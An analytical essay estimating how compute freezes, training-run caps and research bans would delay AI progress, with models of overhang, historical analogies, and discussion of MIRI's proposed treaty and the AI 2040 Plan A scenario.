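A halt to all frontier research would end large training runs, experiments and the search for better methods. A cap on training runs would limit the size of new models, but developers could still run more experiments every year and use what they learned. A freeze on total compute would limit developers to the computing power they already had for training, experiments and running AI systems, though they could still use it to look for better methods.

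### A two-year freeze

Suppose the compute used for AI has been growing fourfold a year, and governments then hold it at its current level for two years. If AI progress depends only on elapsed time, the freeze causes no delay.

If AI follows an experience curve, with experience measured by cumulative compute, a two-year freeze on the rate of compute use delays progress by just over a year. If the current rate is u per year and has been growing fourfold a year, all past use adds up to u/ln 4, or about 0.72u. Two years at the frozen rate add 2u, raising the total to 2.72u, a 3.8-fold increase. Without the freeze, the total would have risen 16-fold, and it would have reached the 3.8-fold increase in ln 3.8/ln 4 years, or a little under one year. The delay is shorter than the freeze because constant use still adds to experience, and it doesn't depend on the learning rate.

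In the research-effort model, ability depends on effective compute, A·C. Suppose that methods (A) had been improving threefold a year while training compute (C) grew fourfold. Effective compute was then growing 12-fold a year, and would have grown 144-fold in two years. During the freeze C stays the same, and the research-effort equation gives:

A = (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

A starts at 1, t is the number of years since the freeze began, and g is the rate at which methods were improving at that moment, ln 3 or about 1.10. Lambda drops out because experiment compute does not change. If β is 1, methods improve by the same absolute amount each year, and after two years A is 1 + 1.10 × 2, or 3.2. Normal growth would have raised effective compute 3.2-fold in ln 3.2/ln 12 years, or a little under six months, so the freeze delays progress by about 18 months.

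| β | Growth in effective compute over two frozen years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9-fold | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 4.4-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 18 months |
| 2 | 2.3-fold | 20 months |
| 3 | 2.0-fold | 21 months |

The delay depends little on β. Even if ideas never get harder to find, the developer still loses two years of growth in training compute. The values Whitfill and colleagues used also give a delay of about 18 months if λ is 1. In their model, the time horizon would grow 1.8-fold during the freeze, compared with 11-fold without it.

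In the same example, a complete halt to research and training would delay dangerous capabilities by two years. If governments capped training runs but let experiments keep growing, methods could still improve threefold a year, and the delay would be 13 months.

All these figures leave out research labour, which is a serious omission if AI systems are taking over the research. If those systems could make methods improve ninefold a year with frozen compute, the delay would shrink to about three months, and at 12-fold a year there would be no delay.

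### Stopping compute growth for good

The AI Futures Model includes labour and separates coding from research judgement. With one author's settings, it normally predicts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. When one of its developers stopped all growth in training and experiment compute in the model from the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039, making the wait from 2027 about four times as long. The next step, from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work), would take well over five years instead of 16 months.

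The developer also explained the result with a rough calculation. In the model, ten times as much experiment compute raises research output about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the developer expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. That growth adds roughly 30 to 55 per cent a year to research output, while growth in staff adds 10 to 20 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the growth in research output comes from compute. If compute stopped growing, software progress would gradually slow to 30 per cent of its normal pace, averaging about half over the first 12 years. Software accounts for about half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest, so overall progress would run at about a quarter of its normal pace.

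Continued growth in labour matters much more in a long freeze than in a short one. In the two-year example with β at 1, where labour has no effect, three years' worth of normal progress would take more than 1,500 years with frozen compute. That figure is not a literal forecast, but it shows why a formula that works for a short pause may be useless for an indefinite one.

Freezing compute growth at the start of 2029 instead of 2027 would delay automated coding much less. Coding would be fully automated in March 2031, only about a year later than without a freeze. A freeze takes away only future growth, so it has little effect at first, and after two more years of growth, full automation would already be close. The later freeze would still slow the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which would take four years.

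Informal guesses about the length of the delay vary widely. One participant in an online debate thought that ending chip production worldwide would multiply the remaining time by 1.3 to 3. Another thought that heavily restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Working with a tenth of the compute

Governments could also take existing chips out of use. This could slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research and progress becomes very fast. *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's list of open research questions, gives a best guess that the explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

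The estimate of a sixfold slowdown comes from a 2026 analysis that compares two companies with equally capable AI. One keeps its current compute, while the other loses nine-tenths of it, with the cut spread evenly across experiments, AI researchers and training runs. Neither company gets more compute afterwards, so the sixfold slowdown is in addition to any slowdown caused by freezing compute at its current level.

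Multiplying current training compute by the efficiency of current methods would give a misleading answer here. A company that loses its chips keeps the models it has already trained, so its best AI does not suddenly get worse. But better methods do not improve old training runs either, and the company has to spend new compute to benefit from them. The analysis therefore treats ability as a stock, X, that training adds to:

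dX/dt = T·A

T is the compute used for training each year. When T falls to a tenth of its previous level, the growth rate of X also falls to a tenth. The growth rate then partly recovers, because A keeps rising while X barely changes. Eventually X grows at the same rate as A.

Let N be the final slowdown, and let f be the factor by which the loss of compute reduces research output. The company with fewer chips needs better methods to reach the same ability, and if β is above zero, those better methods are harder to improve further. Suppose that its methods have to be q times as efficient. Then N = 10/q and N = f·q^β, which together give:

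N = f^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If a tenfold cut in compute reduces research output 2.5-fold, the slowdown N depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. N is 5 when β is 1 and 6.3 when β is 2. It is 2.5 if ideas never get harder to find, and approaches 10 if they get harder very quickly.

These results depend on guesses about the current pace of software progress, which cause most of the uncertainty, and on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments matter. The analysis assumes that a company can improve its existing AI indefinitely. If some advances required training a new model from scratch, losing chips would slow the company more.

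A sixfold slowdown would stretch a one-year explosion to six years, but a two-month explosion would still take only a year. The delay also depends on timing. Another modeller used a similar framework to consider an attack on the AI supply chain that also deprived the leading company of 90 per cent of its compute. In the model, this delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if it happened early, but by only six months if training was almost complete.

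### Would progress catch up afterwards?

Progress could speed up after a restriction ends, because unused potential, such as new chips that nobody may use for training, can build up in the meantime. This unused potential is called an overhang. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. In one, AI quickly returns to the curve it would have followed without the restriction. In the other, it resumes at its old rate from where it stopped and remains behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome between the two.

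The delay caused by the two-year freeze depends on whether the supply of chips keeps growing. Suppose β is 1 and the freeze limited only the use of compute, while factories kept making chips at the normal pace. Compute could then jump 16-fold when the freeze ended. Once developers had time to train new models, only the shortfall in methods would remain, and the delay would fall from 18 months to about five. If the freeze had also stopped growth in the number of chips, compute would have to grow again from its frozen level.

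| Compute after the freeze | Delay when the freeze ends | Delay a year later | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to its old trend | 18 months, then quickly about 5 | About 1 month | Almost none |
| Grows fourfold a year from the frozen level | 18 months | 21 months | 24 months |

In the second case, the delay keeps growing after the freeze ends because researchers still have less compute for experiments than they would have had without the freeze.

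After a pause, AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully with its earlier trend, even if developers have plenty of chips. Stein-Perlman points out that developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A pause would also interrupt the revenue, investment and AI-assisted research that normally speed up development.

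An overhang becomes dangerous if the restriction ends suddenly, which could happen because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government fears that a rival is getting ahead. Companies might also find a way around the limit. If the restriction lasts, or if governments raise the limit gradually, the overhang causes no sudden jump.

### Looking for overhang in history

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of overhang. A clear example would show steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because something the technology depends on had kept improving during the pause.

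The closest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once record-breakers fitted jet engines to cars, the record rose very quickly for two years and almost reached its old trend before stopping again. Few people put money into breaking the record, so a more valuable technology might have caught up sooner.

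Progress in optical cables paused because one new generation needed three changes at once. That generation arrived late and brought a large improvement, so the pause looks more like a textbook case on a graph. But its cause was technical, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology that could have kept improving.

American Prohibition banned alcohol for 13 years, until 1933. Industrial methods improved during that time, which could have made alcohol much cheaper to produce. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

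Heninger offers several reasons why overhang might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. Investors and talented people may also leave a banned field, and the people may be slow to return. A ban can also slow progress in what the banned technology depends on. AI companies are among the main customers for advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve those chips if AI development stopped.

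These are good reasons not to assume that AI would catch up completely. But the search is weaker evidence against overhang than the number of graphs suggests, because very few of the graphs contain a long pause with an outside cause. The land speed record is one that does, and progress there largely caught up once the better engines became available.

### A disputed naval example

One reader suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as another case. The treaty from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 limited battleship construction until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small one, then built well over a hundred more. Counting each small carrier as 30 per cent of a large one, the reader calculated that the carrier fleet had grown more than eightfold by 1945.

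Heninger looked into the example and found data on the total tonnage of national navies. The American figures, and perhaps the Italian ones, seemed to show an overhang, but those of the other great powers did not. A naval historian he consulted persuaded him that the data were unreliable, with some figures wrong by about a factor of ten. The historian also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Without the war, in the historian's view, it would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945, even if there had been no treaty.

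That objection is convincing. The number of ships mostly reflects how much a country spends on its navy, and the war would have raised spending with or without a treaty. The aircraft are a better parallel to AI, because better aircraft made carriers more powerful while the treaty limited the ships. The treaty's history is also a warning about enforcement. Britain exploited a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left.

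### Why OpenAI's pauses reveal little

OpenAI's interruptions in the summer of 2026 were too short to provide more direct evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so losing two full weeks of progress would lower a model's score by about 0.6 points, which is usually less than the uncertainty in the score.

OpenAI's two-week pause also covered only some reinforcement learning, and its later limits on Astra mostly moved chips to other models. Researchers could have used the time to plan experiments or analyse earlier ones, then worked faster when training resumed. A pause of several years could cause investors to leave, staff to change careers, and a large stock of unused chips to build up, but a few weeks is too short for any of these effects.

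### A low cap with limits on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has proposed a much longer halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades.

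| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The limit is below the compute used for many existing models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4×10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing AI systems, but nobody could have more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site.

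The treaty would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary for three reasons. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A single invention could bring several years of progress at once, with little warning. And someone might find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less compute.

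Because some algorithms are scale-dependent, a cap on training runs would itself slow the threefold trend, which weakens the argument based on that trend. Forethought concludes that a firm cap would work better than MIRI assumed and that a research ban would be less necessary.

Forethought puts current training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the proposed limit. Developers under the cap would need methods 100 times as efficient just to match today's models.

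| Progress in methods at a fixed scale | Time for a 10^24 FLOP run to match a current 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year, the usual estimate | About 4 years |
| Doubling every 13 months, from Gundlach and colleagues' figures at 10^18 FLOP | About 7 years |
| 1.57-fold a year, from Patel and Han's experiments | About 10 years |

These times are based on research continuing at its past pace, so a successful research ban would make them longer. But they are also based on methods improving as much at 10^24 FLOP as they did in the much smaller experiments, and nobody knows whether they would. Scale-dependence also does not refute the other two arguments for limiting research, since a sudden invention or a new approach might work well with few chips.

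The agreement could also leave an overhang, because it allows existing chips to remain in monitored data centres. A country that left the treaty could quickly start training runs far above the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and say that if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using safe AI systems, and they rely on inspections and enforcement to stop anyone from exceeding the limit.

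The cap would also come too late if developers had already trained a dangerous model. Governments would then have to control how people ran existing AI systems as well as how they trained new ones. They would also have to control how people ran any AI that could do much of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods even if no one trained a larger model.

### More compute and slower algorithms

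AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay is part of the plan, not an estimate of how long a compute cap alone would delay superintelligence.

The scenario in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* includes a temporary halt to new training runs. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* likens MIRI's proposal to the scenario's ban on compute-heavy AI research, which lasts about six months in 2029. Training then resumes under joint supervision. Both countries raise a limit on AI ability together, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They then use AIs at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

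The plan's supporters do not expect an indefinite pause to last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. A country might also hide some chips, but the plan assumes that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of them and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion. On those assumptions, governments should aim to solve the safety problem within a decade or two.

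Plan A allows compute to keep growing but is meant to slow the improvement of algorithms. Forethought says training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 FLOP in 2035. The plan would make research public, partly to reduce what companies gain from discovering something first.

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this would make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. Total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast), or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

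These figures are very uncertain. If the speed-up for each tenfold increase could be anything from 3.5 to 8, the explosion in 2040 might be 150 or 4,000 times as fast. Nobody has tested whether the same relationship holds over a 10,000-fold increase, and other delays would probably slow research at some point. But the danger remains even at the low end of the range, where a 12-fold speed-up by 2033 would mean that a year's progress took a month.

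Algorithms would create a second overhang. Researchers would publish new methods, but the governments could forbid companies from using the dangerous ones. A country that broke the agreement could then adopt all the forbidden methods at once.

Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent this. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to either join the race or trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres and much of the new industry that depended on AI. If the explosion took only a week, hesitating for a few days could leave China too late to respond.

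*Plan A by AI 2040*, a response to Davidson, questions whether speed is the main danger. If researchers learn more each year about how to make AI safe, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would start with more safety knowledge than one in 2030. People and AI systems might also choose not to go as fast as possible. The objection is reasonable, but safety knowledge helps only if people have time to apply it, and a country racing to stay ahead might not take that time.

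Scale-dependence causes a separate problem for Plan A. Forethought expects limits on algorithms to be less effective while compute keeps growing, because larger training runs make the best new methods easier to find. MIRI's low cap would make those methods harder to find.

Davidson suggests reversing the plan, so that governments stop the growth of computing capacity and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this proved a mistake, they could add chips later, but destroying data centres that had become valuable would be very hard. AI Futures Project also wants to study a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute, which it says would be easier to enforce. It does not know how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress.

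Relying on software has drawbacks too. A large model that reasons in readable text may be safer than a smaller, more efficient one whose reasoning people cannot follow. Software is also much easier to steal than a data centre, so better methods could help secret projects. Davidson suggests favouring methods that work well only with a lot of compute, because a secret project with few chips would gain little from stealing such methods.
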